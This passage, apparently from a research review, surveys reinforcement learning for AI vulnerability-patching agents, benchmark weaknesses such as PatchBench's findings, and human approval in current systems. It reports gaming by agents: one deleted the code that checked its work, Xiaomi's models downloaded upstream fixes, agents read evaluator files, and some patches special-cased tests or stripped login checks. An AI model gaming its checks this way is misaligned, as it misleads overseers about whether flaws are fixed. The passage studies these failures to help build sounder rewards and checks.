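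A test by Yang and colleagues gives better evidence that their model learned more than surface patterns. They renamed one variable in each vulnerable function, which doesn't change what the code does. Their model's score fell by about 3%, while the score of VulMaster, an older system trained by imitation, fell by about 15%.

Static analysis, which examines code without running it, offers another source of rewards. *SYNTHFIX* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewards patches for sound structure and for passing Semgrep, a tool that searches code for known insecure patterns. It tests four models on two collections of mostly general bug fixes. Compared with learning from examples, training on this reward alone lowered the share of exact matches on the JavaScript collection and raised it on the C collection for all four models. For CodeLLaMA-7B, the share fell from 30.8% to 23.4% in JavaScript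 and rose from 18.7% to 31.2% in C. Switching between the two kinds of training worked better than either alone, reaching 42.0% in JavaScript and 35.6% in C. A static analyzer can recognize only the patterns written into its rules, so it cannot confirm that a patch has stopped a particular crash.

### Rewards for passing checks

Running the patched program shows directly whether the known crash still happens, and any fix that works gets full credit, even if it differs greatly from the developers' fix. However, a patch can also be rewarded for passing the checks without fixing the vulnerability. The main drawback is the time it takes to build the program. At LinkedIn, a build took about three minutes on average and occasionally more than an hour. At three minutes per build, a group of 12 attempts with five builds each needs three hours of building, although the attempts can run in parallel.

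*Reinforcement Building* compared this kind of training with its own method. It trained Gemma-4-31B using GRPO and a reward of 1 or 0, adjusting only a small set of added weights. After 384 training attempts, the model's success rate on SEC-bench, a set of 200 public vulnerabilities from projects that did not appear in training, rose from 45.5% to 57.5%, or 24 more vulnerabilities fixed. Its success rate also rose on two harder benchmarks, from 40.2% to 53.7% and from 5.3% to 17.0%. The agent's tools and instructions stayed the same, so these gains come from the training. With 1,408 attempts, its success rate on SEC-bench reached 77.7%.

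Gemma-4-E4B's success rate was 4.8% before training and 4.5% after, and it had still not improved significantly after 3,584 attempts. Training did make the model submit patches more often, but most of the additional patches did not build. The lack of improvement is consistent with how GRPO works, since a model that almost never succeeds rarely produces a group it can learn from.

Even the larger model still failed to finish 35% of its test attempts after training, down from 45%. Repeating the same command caused most of these failures before training and remained the most common failure afterward. A reward of 0 does not distinguish repetition from other causes of failure.

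### Gains that stayed in one environment

LinkedIn's system tries to fix code changes that fail to build. It reads the error log, looks up fixes that worked before, and gives a language model one error and one suggested fix. The model can search and edit files, upgrade libraries and start a build. If a new error appears, the system repeats the process. A second language model checks that the final change has not reduced the code's test coverage.

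The full system was too slow for reinforcement learning, so Zhu and colleagues built a simplified version with the same tools and the same kinds of problem. It left out the second language model, started each task from one fixed error, replaced some slow operations with saved results, and ended each attempt after 30 steps instead of 50. They trained Qwen3-32B in this version with GRPO, using only problems whose first build took less than 100 seconds.

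In the simplified version, the model's success rate rose after training from 17% to 24% on the test problems and from 7% to 27% on a separate validation set. In the full system, the trained model did only marginally better than the original.

Gains from training in the full system also failed to carry over to the simplified version. A version of Qwen3-32B trained on successful runs in the full system solved 12.3% of the test problems there, close to GPT-4.1's 15.1%, but it did no better than the original model in the simplified version. The two environments shared their tools and came from the same company's code, so quite small differences were enough to cancel out the training. A patching agent can therefore have a sim-to-real gap even though it works on real code.

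These results come from build failures, and 81% of the errors in the training data involved outside libraries. After training, 71% of the agent's tool calls started a build and 14% upgraded a library. This strategy suits such errors but would rarely repair a memory flaw in the project's own code. When Zhu and colleagues trained for three times as long, the success rate rose to 65%, but only because the agent had started deleting the code that checked its work.

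The table below gives the main before-and-after results. The measures differ too much to compare one row with another.

| Source | Reward | Measure | Without reinforcement learning | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Similar text | General bugs fixed | 29.6% (learned from examples) | 34.8% |
| Wen and colleagues | Judge's verdict and similar text | Patches identical to developers' | 22.3% (learned from examples) | 24.8% |
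| Yang and colleagues | Similar text and structure | Similarity score, first test set | 29.6 (learned from examples) | 36.1 |
| *Reinforcement Building*, Gemma-4-31B | Builds and stops the PoC | Vulnerabilities fixed | 45.5% (original model) | 57.5% |
| *Reinforcement Building*, Gemma-4-E4B | Builds and stops the PoC | Vulnerabilities fixed | 4.8% (original model) | 4.5% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Builds | Build failures fixed, simplified version | 17% (original model) | 24% |

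### Team Atlanta's retrieval model

Team Atlanta, which won the AI Cyber Challenge, used reinforcement learning for a narrower task than writing patches. Its *Teaching LLMs to Retrieve* describes a small model that finds the code a larger model needs to see before writing a patch.

The team had noticed the problem in the semifinal, on a flaw in the web server Nginx. A patch for it depended on two type definitions stored elsewhere in the code. Only 5 of 20 patches compiled when the model's input lacked these definitions, compared with 18 of 20 when it included them. The team had added the definitions by hand, so this improvement shows that context matters but is not a result of training. The whole codebase would not fit into the model's input, and paying for so much text on every attempt would be expensive, so the team trained a model to choose what to include.

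One system uses reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.2-3B, which has 3 billion parameters, to gather code for a patch. The model reads the crash report and requests the definitions of particular functions or data types. A program looks them up and adds them to the model's input, and the model can then request more. After four rounds, GPT-4.1 receives everything collected and writes the patch. The small model receives one reward for well-formed requests and another if the patch compiles, preserves the program's functions and fixes the vulnerability. The researchers could therefore improve the system through training without changing GPT-4.1.

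One practice flaw, in a simplified version of Nginx, let a web request set a bit outside a small array because the code miscalculated the array's upper limit. In the first round, the model requested the function named in the crash report. In the second, it requested the array's definition and a constant whose name suggested a limit. GPT-4.1 then replaced the faulty calculation with that constant, which had a value of 64. Patches without the constant consistently failed.

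Training covered 7 vulnerabilities and used GRPO with groups of 12 attempts. The model trained on one vulnerability until its success leveled off, then moved to the next. Often one of the 12 attempts succeeded long before the average began to rise. The average then rose in jumps as the model learned to request one crucial definition after another. On some projects the reward stayed at zero for long periods.

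The team tested three saved versions of the model on 18 vulnerabilities, and the versions produced 9, 11 and 10 sound patches. All three fixed some of the flaws and failed to fix others, including two in the remote-desktop program FreeRDP. A difference of one or two patches out of 18 could easily be due to chance, so the results do not show that the model was still improving between versions.

It is also unclear how much the training helped. *Teaching LLMs to Retrieve* describes the original Llama model's performance as fair and credits training with a significant improvement, but gives no score for the original model on the 18 vulnerabilities. GPT-4.1 wrote all the patches, so an untrained retriever might have led to many of the same fixes. The paper also does not specify whether the 18 vulnerabilities include the 7 used in training.

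Team Atlanta also reports that as the model adapted to a new vulnerability, it lost some of what it had learned on previous ones, a common problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Training on one vulnerability at a time saves memory but makes forgetting more likely. *SeCuRepair* tries to prevent forgetting by keeping easier examples in the training set when it adds harder ones. Team Atlanta suggests mixing old examples into the training data as future work.

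During the final, the agent using this model produced a sound patch for a memory flaw in the network analyzer Wireshark. That shows the design could work on unfamiliar code, but it is a single case. Late changes to the rules had left the team little time for training and testing.

A later Cisco project, *Antares* (Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues, 2026), trained small models for a similar job, finding the files that contain a vulnerability. The model receives only the general category of the flaw and can run 15 read-only commands. Its reward is more direct than in Team Atlanta's design because it depends mainly on whether the model names the right files. Scoring an attempt therefore requires no patch, build or second model, whereas in Team Atlanta's design a perfect set of requests can still earn nothing for soundness if GPT-4.1 writes a bad patch.

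The 3-billion-parameter Antares model scored 0.223 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the share of its answers that were right with the share of vulnerable files it found. GPT-5.5 scored 0.229 at its highest reasoning setting. The original models scored almost zero, mainly because they could not operate the terminal properly. Vijay and colleagues also trained them on worked examples before using GRPO, so reinforcement learning accounts for only part of the improvement. The task remains hard, since both Antares and GPT-5.5 found only about 22% of the vulnerable files on average.

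### Improving the tools instead of the model

*Reinforcement Building*, published in November 2026, uses the cycle of attempts and scores to edit the model's harness instead of its weights. The harness includes the model's instructions, tools, notes and step limits.

In each round, the model attempts each of 24 training vulnerabilities twice. A second, stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, reads the full record of every attempt along with the developers' fixes. It compares failures with successes and proposes two plans of up to six edits each. The program then tests both plans on a separate set of 40 vulnerabilities and keeps the better one only if it passes a statistical test and then a second test on fresh attempts. Across the builds for the two Gemma models, 17 of 22 rounds ended with no change.

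The edits addressed specific failures. Gemma-4-31B sometimes wrote its reasoning as comments inside its commands. Claude found that the model fixed 70% of the vulnerabilities when it did this early and often, compared with 43% otherwise. Requiring these comments raised success on the separate test set by 32.5 percentage points. For Gemma-4-E4B, Claude wrote a tool that rebuilds the program and runs the PoC in one step, so the model could no longer test an old version by mistake. With the new harness, the model fixed the GPAC flaw in 11 steps.

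On SEC-bench, the new harness raised Gemma-4-31B from 45.5% to 77.7%, Gemma-4-E4B from 4.8% to 40.8%, and GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, from 59.5% to 91.8%. Gemma-4-E4B improved even though GRPO had failed on the same model with the same training vulnerabilities. A written record of a failed attempt is more informative than a reward of 0 because it can show what went wrong.

The comparison with GRPO is uneven, however. *Reinforcement Building* reports that Gemma-4-31B reached 77.7% after 190 training attempts, while GRPO needed 1,408. The 190 apparently covers only practice attempts, and testing the current harness and two alternatives on 40 vulnerabilities takes at least another 120 attempts per round. Claude's help in improving the harness also matters a great deal, since Gemma-4-31B's success rate rose by only 6.5 points when it had to improve the harness itself. GRPO had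 no such help, and the paper acknowledges that a more detailed reward might have improved GRPO's results with the smaller model.

For most security teams, editing the harness is still the more practical choice. The calls to Claude for Gemma-4-31B cost about $22, while GRPO needed about three hours of GPU training in every round. Editing the harness also works on models whose weights are secret, and people can read the harness before they use it. But a harness built for one model may not suit another. One built for Muse-Glimmer-30B, a Meta model, lowered GPT-OSS-120B's success rate by 12.2 points.

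### What AI laboratories have disclosed

The companies that make the strongest models can train them on far more tasks than these research groups can, but they may publish little about how they do it. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (October 2025) says that a small research team worked to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 better at finding vulnerabilities in code, patching them and testing simulated networks for weaknesses. The team avoided improving skills that would clearly favor attackers, such as writing malware.

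Anthropic's account does not describe the training method, data or reward, so it is unclear whether the team used reinforcement learning on patches, whether it scored patches by running them, or what it did to prevent false fixes. Anthropic reports a preliminary test in which Claude wrote patches for known vulnerabilities, compared them with the developers' fixes, and judged 15% to be equivalent in meaning. Anthropic notes that the true success rate may be higher because a correct patch can differ from the developers' fix. The company describes patching as an ability that emerges from general progress and that focused research could improve, and it gives no comparable figure for an earlier model, so the result does not show what the team's work added.

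Meta disclosed much more about *SWE-RL*, including the reward, the training settings and the code. But *SWE-RL* trained a research model, built on Llama 3, to fix general bugs, and its recipe may have little in common with how Meta trains its current models. In *Reinforcement Building*, Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B fixed 87.5% of the SEC-bench vulnerabilities with only the basic harness, while Gemma-4-31B, which is about the same size, fixed 41.5% in the same tests. No method in the paper improved Gemma-4-31B by as much as that gap, which the paper does not explain. Meta may have trained Muse-Glimmer-30B on repair tasks, or the model may be better at programming or have seen these public vulnerabilities and their fixes during training.

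## Whether patches that pass the checks fix the flaw

SEC-bench, the benchmark used in *Reinforcement Building*, accepts a patch if the program builds and one known input no longer crashes it. In *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 97.3% of the tasks in a 300-task version of SEC-bench. A year earlier, *VulnRepairEval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that the best of 12 models stopped the original exploit for only 5 of 23 Python vulnerabilities.

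The tasks and tools differed, but stopping one known attack has clearly become easy for the best agents. Stopping it is weak evidence that the patch fixes the flaw, because the attack's input follows one path through the program, and a patch can block that path while leaving the flaw in place.

### A guard in the wrong place

One of the SEC-bench vulnerabilities is in mruby, a small version of the Ruby language. A compiler translates a Ruby program into simple instructions, and a virtual machine then executes them. If a function call has 14 or fewer arguments (the values passed to the function), the compiler passes them one by one. If it has 15 or more, the compiler has to pack them into an array, because the virtual machine is written to read them from one.

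In one kind of assignment, two extra values are passed with the ordinary arguments, so the compiler should start packing at 13 ordinary arguments, but it started at 14. With exactly 13, the total was 15 and the compiler had packed nothing. The virtual machine then treated an ordinary value as the address of an array and read memory it should not have. The sanitizer reported a crash in the virtual machine, although the mistake was in the compiler.

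mruby's developers corrected the compiler's condition. The agent that Shen and colleagues tested left the compiler alone and added a check at the crash site, so that the virtual machine first confirms that the value is an array. The reported crash stopped and the patch passed. But several routines in the virtual machine read arguments, and the agent had guarded only one of them, so a similar assignment elsewhere still reads out of bounds. The guard can also fail silently. If the first argument happens to be an array, it passes the check, and the virtual machine unpacks it as though it were the whole argument list. The program keeps running with the wrong values.

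A crash report lists the functions that were running when the program failed, which makes them an obvious place to edit. Codex edited at least one of them in 81% of its SEC-bench patches. In 92 tasks, the developers had fixed the flaw outside these functions, yet 64% of Codex's patches for those tasks edited a listed function and passed the checks.

### What PatchBench found

Shen and colleagues built PatchBench to test for this. It has 213 tasks from 32 C and C++ projects, and the correct fix for each one lies outside the functions in the crash report. They moved each flaw into a newer version of its project and rewrote the code around it, so an agent could not simply reproduce the old patch. They also checked the developers' fixes by hand and dropped tasks where the fix had missed the cause.

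To grade a patch, they first ran two ten-minute rounds of fuzzing on each flaw, which produced more inputs that trigger the flaw as well as harmless ones. An acceptable patch must stop all the crashes and pass the project's own tests. On the harmless inputs, it must also cause no new memory errors and give the same output as a correctly patched version. The table shows six of the 11 agents and the average for all 11.

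| Agent | Stops the original crash | Stops related crashes | Keeps intended behavior | Passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 70.0% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis | 92.0% | 70.9% | 66.7% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 64.8% | 44.1% |
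| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |
| Average of all 11 | 83.1% | 65.9% | 63.4% | 45.3% |

The average agent's success rate is 1.83 times as high under the original crash test as under the full set of checks. The crash test also ranks agents incorrectly. GPT-5 stops far more of the original crashes than Gemini 3.5 Flash but produces slightly fewer acceptable patches. Raising the budget limit from $5 to $25 per task increased Codex's score only from 59.2% to 61.5%. Sixty-seven of the tasks were not solved by any agent.

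Codex wrote 81 patches that stopped the original crash but failed the other checks. In 41 of them, it added a local guard that missed other routes to the same flaw, much as in mruby. Some agents did more damage. For example, Buttercup, another entry from the AI Cyber Challenge, stopped an overflow in the network tool nDPI by deleting the whole block of code that extracted information about encrypted connections.

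Comparing outputs could reject a good patch, since two good patches can behave a little differently. Shen and colleagues checked for this by reading the 18 Codex patches that failed only the output comparison, and none had fixed the vulnerability.

Atlantis, which won that contest, did worse than the three leading general-purpose agents despite a budget of up to $20 per task. Shen and colleagues partly blame fixed workflows designed for weaker models, such as a component that can edit only one function per patch.

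PatchBench leaves out every flaw whose fix is in code named in the crash report, where a local edit is more likely to be right, so these percentages do not estimate how often agents repair vulnerabilities in general. Only 92 of the 300 SEC-bench tasks would meet PatchBench's first requirement. PatchBench's results are better evidence about the crash test, which accepted nearly all of the leading agents' patches even though roughly two in five were bad.

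### Tests written by the maintainers

Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, reached a similar result with a different check. When developers fix a bug, they often add a test that records how the program should behave after the fix. The three Northwestern University researchers collected 112 security-relevant bugs with such tests from 84 projects in C, C++, Go and Rust. They ran three Claude models in the same agent software and hid the tests from the models.

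| Model | Stops the known crash | Passes the project's older tests | Passes the developers' new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

Even with Opus 4.7, about a third of the patches that stopped the crash failed the new tests. Nearly every patch passed the older tests, so adding a project's existing tests to the crash check during training may give less protection against faulty patches than it appears to.

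A patch can fail the developers' tests even though it fixes the flaw. PHP's `range()` function crashed on certain mixtures of argument types, and the developers corrected how it classified its arguments. Le and colleagues describe a more defensive patch that raises an error whenever either argument is not text. This stops the crash, but it also rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, a call that PHP deliberately allows, so it breaks working programs. The gap in the table includes both patches like this one and patches that leave the flaw in place, so it does not measure the rate of security failures.

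The scores also depend on what the agent is told. Instructions for building and testing the code raised Sonnet 4.0's success at stopping C and C++ crashes from 72% to 92%, but its pass rate on the developers' tests rose only from 28% to 36%. For Go bugs, showing the model a readable program that triggered the flaw raised the first rate from 69% to 95%, but the second only from 42% to 48%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller differences could be noise.

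### Six difficult vulnerabilities

The most pessimistic figures come from the company 1Password, whose *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) summarizes a study known as FLAWED. The study tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six vulnerabilities disclosed between March and May 2026, including flaws in Linux, Chrome and the mail server Exim. The dates make it unlikely that either model had seen the fixes in training.

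For each vulnerability, each model worked under three sets of constraints with nine different prompts, and made 20 attempts at every combination. Some prompts gave wrong information about the cause or the fix. Of the 6,080 patches that 1Password counted:

- 26.0% fixed the vulnerability cleanly
- 20.1% fixed it but wrongly changed what the program did
- 53.9% left it open, introduced a new vulnerability, or both

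The share of clean fixes was 31% with correct guidance and 15% with wrong guidance. More than a third of the patches that closed the vulnerability were fragile. In Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, user input could reach a component that executes expressions. Both models often filtered out selected characters instead of switching to a restricted version of the component, which was the sound fix.

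These averages are weak evidence about ordinary vulnerabilities. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet say they picked flaws whose official fixes touched several files, functions or code paths. The thousands of attempts covered only six flaws, and success varied widely among them. The average also depends on the share of misleading prompts, which the researchers chose. 1Password has since acknowledged criticism that its constraints may have held the models back.

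The company also had something to gain from a striking result, because it sells security software and the study was its new research lab's first project. But it released all the patches and its tools, so others can check the grading, which is the weakest part of the study. The two models graded their own patches and each other's. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile blog post, cites the paper's own finding that these grades matched human review only 65.9% of the time. It adds that the graders caught 24 of the 248 Linux patches that repeated a mistake from the maintainers' first fix, which had served as the answer key.

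Missing a defect makes a model look better, so this error suggests that the true share of clean fixes was lower than 26%. The post instead treats it as proof that the headline figures are false. A better objection is that nobody measured how often programmers would have fixed the same six flaws cleanly on a first attempt. The Linux maintainers did not fix them cleanly on theirs.

### Remembered and looked-up fixes

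An agent can also pass by copying the published fix. The copied patch may be good, but it provides little evidence of how the agent would handle a new flaw. Shen and colleagues measured how closely agents' patches for SEC-bench resembled the developers' own, using a score that compares the edits and surrounding code but ignores comments and the wording of messages. They treated patches that scored above a threshold as memorized, and checked the threshold against the judgments of three security researchers. On average, 25% of the agents' patches were above it. In one image-processing library, Codex inserted the same condition as the developers in the same place, with a differently worded error message.

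When the same three models received only the relevant code, with no tools and no access to the rest of the project, they averaged 11%. Shen and colleagues suggest that an agent's wider view of the code helps the model recall the fix. Another possible explanation is that agents with a command line read the fix in the project's version history. According to Le and colleagues, SEC-bench leaves each project's full history in place, including the later commit with the fix.

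Some of the similarity could also arise without recall, because small mistakes often have one obvious correction. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked a model for deliberately wrong patches that would still pass a project's tests. When the model was not shown the official fix, 31% of the patches that passed were that fix, though Rajan notes that the model may have remembered some of these too. The 25% is therefore better treated as a reason for caution about SEC-bench scores than as a measured rate of recall.

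On PatchBench, at most 1.4% of any tested agent's patches scored above the threshold. The rewritten code was meant to keep this share low, but harder tasks also contributed. About 40% of the patches scored zero because they edited a different part of the code than the correct fix did.

Le and colleagues caught agents looking up existing fixes. With web search switched on, Claude Code fetched the published fix for a flaw in a Go compression package within its first four tool calls, and later cited the page. In another run, where the project's history was still available, the agent looked up an earlier, related bug and copied its fix almost line for line, as a sensible human developer might have done. In a third case, the agent could read the evaluator's files, followed a path to the official patch and reproduced it.

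Stricter tests cannot catch this kind of shortcut, because the copied patch works. The first two of these patches passed the developers' tests as well as the crash check. Preventing the shortcut requires removing the official fix from the environment. 1Password instead searched its records afterward and excluded 400 of 6,480 attempts (about 6%) in which a model appeared to have looked for the fix.

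### When the check is also the reward

A benchmark that accepts a bad patch produces a misleading score. If the same check supplies the reward in training, the model also learns to write more patches like that one.

Suppose a model makes 12 attempts at the mruby flaw. Three correct the compiler, three add the guard in the virtual machine, and six fail. If the check only reruns the known crash, GRPO gives all six passing attempts an advantage of +1.00, so it reinforces the guard as strongly as the real fix. A check that rejected the guard would give the real fixes +1.73 and the guards −0.58. On a hard flaw where only guards ever pass, the crash check would reward only guards. If Codex's patches on PatchBench had been training attempts with the original crash as the only check, 81 of the 207 rewards, or 39%, would have gone to bad patches.

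The best measurements of false passes in real training data come from general code repair. Rajan examined 5,016 recorded attempts that the SWE-smith project used to train a coding model. The project kept each attempt because its patch passed the tests. The model learned by imitating these attempts rather than by reinforcement learning, but the tests determined what it learned from, much as they do in reinforcement learning.

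Rajan took 873 patches whose text differed from the official fix and ran each alongside that fix on a range of inputs. Of these, 60.7% behaved differently from the fix on at least one input, and 19.4% did so on a case described in the task itself. The second figure is more useful because a difference on an obscure input may not matter, but it is still an upper limit on the share of wrong fixes, since some of the differences were only in ordering or formatting. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed each case and judged 6.9% of the 873 patches to be wrong. A second model's verdicts gave a range of 6.4% to 10.5%, and no person labeled any of the cases.

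Some of the wrong patches look like deliberate evasion. One makes an exception for the exact path that the test checks. Another checks for the test's random numbers and returns answers from a prepared table. A third removes security checks from a login service, which shows that even an ordinary programming task can reward a patch that creates a vulnerability. Rajan found lower rates in two other training sets, 5.4% and 2.3%.

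Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, describes reward hacking during reinforcement learning. The models had to fix a bug using a bug report and an old copy of the code. Some instead installed a newer release of the software and read the fix in it, or downloaded the corrected file from the project's website. Xiaomi cut off network access, deleted later versions and leftover build files, and had a separate agent search the environments for leaks until it could find no more. It also gave attempts with confirmed hacking a reward of zero. The share of such attempts then stayed below 2%, although that counts only the hacking the auditors recognized.

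Xiaomi also compared models trained with and without a grader that ranks the patches that pass. Without the grader, models rewarded for passing tests increasingly wrote patches that hid errors and loosened validation. Xiaomi is reporting on its own training, but the comparison is fairly direct evidence that a reward based on tests alone can make code worse in ways the tests miss.

Whether the same thing happens to patching agents is less certain. Xiaomi used its security tasks to train models to reproduce vulnerabilities, and the leaked fixes turned up in ordinary repair tasks. PatchBench and the Northwestern study tested finished agents without training any. Together, these findings make the risk plausible, since the crash check accepts many bad security patches and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever a check accepts. Some of Gemma-4-31B's gain from GRPO on SEC-bench could come from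 suppressing crashes, which the score can't separate from better repair. The effect might also be small. Rajan cites one controlled experiment with GRPO on simple Python problems, in which leaky tests changed the final result by only 0.20 points.

### Stronger checks and their limits

PatchBench's checks need a correctly patched version of the program for comparison. Trainers have one for old vulnerabilities, so they could use these checks as a reward, but a company facing a new flaw doesn't have one. Shen and colleagues suggest comparing the patch with the vulnerable version in that case, but a correct patch sometimes has to change the program's behavior, as one did in mruby.

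Another approach is to test a patch by attacking it. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) uses one agent to write a working exploit from a description of the flaw and a second agent to write a patch that blocks it. The first agent then looks for a different exploit of the same flaw in the patched program, and the patch must also block any it finds. The agents only make proposals, and a separate program runs each exploit to decide whether it works. A timeout or a failed build counts as inconclusive rather than as a successful repair.

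The main example is a mistake by human developers. A Java library unpacked archives without checking that files stayed inside the chosen folder. A fix in 2016 compared the start of each file's path with the folder's path as plain text. This still allowed files into a neighboring folder whose name began with the chosen folder's name, such as `target_old` when the chosen folder was `target`. The project did not close the gap until 2025.

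In tests on 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java, the attacking agent found another working exploit in 41% of runs after the patch had blocked the first. Iranmanesh and colleagues then tested the final patches against exploits that neither agent had seen. Patches from a single pass by Claude Code blocked 78.1% of the attacks that the official fix stops, and patches from the full process blocked 84.7%. For attacks that get past the official fix, the figures were 42.1% and 62.5%. The full process helps, but the attacking agent's search is limited, so its failure to find an exploit doesn't prove that the patch fixed the flaw.

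*EviRepair* (2026) tests each patch with variations on the attack and with legitimate inputs, which guard against patches that reject too much. A separate agent reviews the patch and the test results without seeing the reasoning of the agent that wrote the patch.

All these methods depend on which inputs someone thought to try. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) points out that a patch can pass the original crash test, the developers' tests and a round of fuzzing while the flaw remains reachable by another path. When Shen and colleagues read the patches that their own PatchBench checks had accepted, they found that about 7% of those from Codex and from Atlantis left part of the cause unfixed.

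The official fix is not always a reliable standard either. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026), a study of vulnerabilities that needed several patches, warns that researchers often assume code is safe once developers have patched it, although the patch may be incomplete or add a new defect. Shen and colleagues found a supposed fix in one public dataset that stopped the crash only by changing how the testing program read its input, leaving the flaw in place.

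Checks can also be too strict. *cve bench* (2026), a comparison of five models on 20 vulnerabilities, reports that five of the security tests rejected valid fixes that differed from the expected one. Correcting the tests raised the models' scores by 3 to 7 points. Le and colleagues saw a correct patch fail because the agent had added its own test to a file that the evaluator also needed to change. In training, an error like this penalizes the agent for a correct patch.

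Language models can easily write the extra tests, but the results are unreliable. In Rajan's experiments on general code, 61.9% of the usable tests that a model wrote to catch bad patches also rejected the official fix. A second model judged whether each test would block the bad patch it was aimed at. It predicted that the test would do so in 61 cases that could be checked by running the code, and it was right in 31 of them. *Vul-R2* similarly uses a model's judgment as part of the reward for security patches. Rajan recommends running each new test on both the official fix and the bad patch, and keeping it only if the official fix passes and the bad patch fails.

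## What the agents may do without approval today

A bad patch can pass its tests, so it matters who checks patches before they reach live software. Developers call many of these systems "autonomous", but the share of the work the systems do themselves can vary widely.

### Steps that "autonomous" can cover

Repairing a vulnerability means finding the flaw, writing a patch, testing it, merging it into the project's official code, and installing the new version on running systems. Different people often control the last two steps. For example, a fix that volunteers merge into an open-source library protects a hospital only after the hospital installs the new version.

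Responding to an intrusion takes three steps: detecting it, recommending a response and executing that response. An analyst decides whether to isolate a server if the program only recommends it, but not if the program isolates the server itself.

The table places the main systems on this scale. Claude Security is Anthropic's product for scanning a customer's code, and CodeMender is Google DeepMind's patching agent. Patch the Planet is part of Daybreak, OpenAI's program for defensive security.

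| System | What it does without a person | Where people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Patching agents in research sandboxes | Write and test patches | Researchers supply the flaw, and the patch stays in the sandbox |
| AI Cyber Challenge finalists | Find flaws, write and test patches, submit them for scoring | Maintainers decide whether to merge fixes for real flaws |
| Claude Security | Finds flaws, rechecks them, writes patches | The customer approves each change |
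| CodeMender | Writes and tests patches | Researchers review each patch before sending it to a project |
| Patch the Planet | Helps experts find and patch flaws | A security engineer reviews each finding, then maintainers decide |
| Response playbooks | Match an alert, select the response and execute it | People write the rule and switch it on beforehand |
| Learned intrusion-response agents | Choose and execute responses | Nobody, but only in simulators and test networks |

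None of these patching systems merges its own patch into a live project or installs it on running machines.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

In the August 2025 final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, systems from seven teams spent about 143 hours finding and patching vulnerabilities. The rules prohibited human interaction, according to the runner-up, Trail of Bits (2025). DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities and patched 43. They submitted patches in 45 minutes on average, and teams spent about $152 per competition task. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 37% of the planted vulnerabilities and patched 25%.

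The totals combine the work of all seven systems. One of them, Trail of Bits' Buttercup, found 28 vulnerabilities and patched 19. Trail of Bits spent $39,600 in the final, including the cost of finding flaws and of failed attempts. That is about $2,100 for each successful patch, so the $152 is not the price of a repaired flaw. The 45 minutes leaves out the time a maintainer would need to read the patch and decide whether to merge it.

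The systems found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these and 11 patches for them, while Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) later counted 25 flaws, 12 of them patched, in *SoK*. The organizers arranged for the projects' maintainers to be told privately, so people still controlled what happened to the real software.

The final imitated the routine of a software project by giving systems tasks when, for example, developers released a new version or merged new code. But in several ways the work was easier than maintaining live software. The organizers had planted most of the flaws, and a few were backdoors marked with the word "flag" that a system only had to delete. The organizers scored only projects that came with small test programs for feeding them inputs, which excluded five projects. Each team had up to $135,000 to spend on computing and language models. Zhang and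 colleagues found that a single standard technique could solve about half of the challenges.

The penalty for wrong answers was also small. If half of a system's submissions for a project were wrong, it lost about 6% of its points for that project. A maintainer who merged patches that were wrong half the time would soon break the software. Two teams submitted bursts of bad patches, and fewer than a third of their patches were right. One of them, Theori, would have finished second without the penalty. Even the two highest-scoring systems, Atlantis and Buttercup, got 16% and 21% of their patches wrong.

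These error rates are a good reason to keep a person at the merging step. In a separate laboratory test, Zhang and colleagues had experts read 53 patches that had passed the automatic checks, all written by an August 2025 release of Claude Code. The experts rejected 20. One type of mistake was stopping an endless loop by capping the number of repetitions instead of fixing the cause. Newer models probably do better, but the 2026 PatchBench results show that the problem remains.

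The contest was harsher than normal use in that nobody could restart a stalled system. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on but then almost stopped scoring, probably because a version of Wireshark needed about a terabyte of disk space to build. Another team's main scheduling machine ran out of memory and never recovered. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the difference in scores to this kind of instability. An engineer checking once a day might have prevented much of it, so the ranking is a poor guide to which system would most help a human team.

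The contest provides little evidence about reinforcement learning. Team Atlanta was the only finalist to use a specially trained language model in its patching system, a small one for retrieving code. The others relied on existing models and conventional program analysis.

It is also unclear how easily ordinary projects could adopt these systems. Zhang and colleagues note that the systems ran on rented clusters, while small teams need something cheap that works on one machine. Trail of Bits says Buttercup can run on a laptop. DARPA and its partner agency added $1.4 million in prizes for teams that integrate their systems into critical software.

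### Where people approve patches in current products

Anthropic's *Claude Security* describes a product that automatically finds flaws and writes patches but does not merge them. It can scan code on a schedule. The model checks each finding a second time to prove or disprove it, then writes a patch and puts it on a separate branch of the code. The customer sees the proposed changes in a dashboard, and the page states that "nothing ships without your approval."

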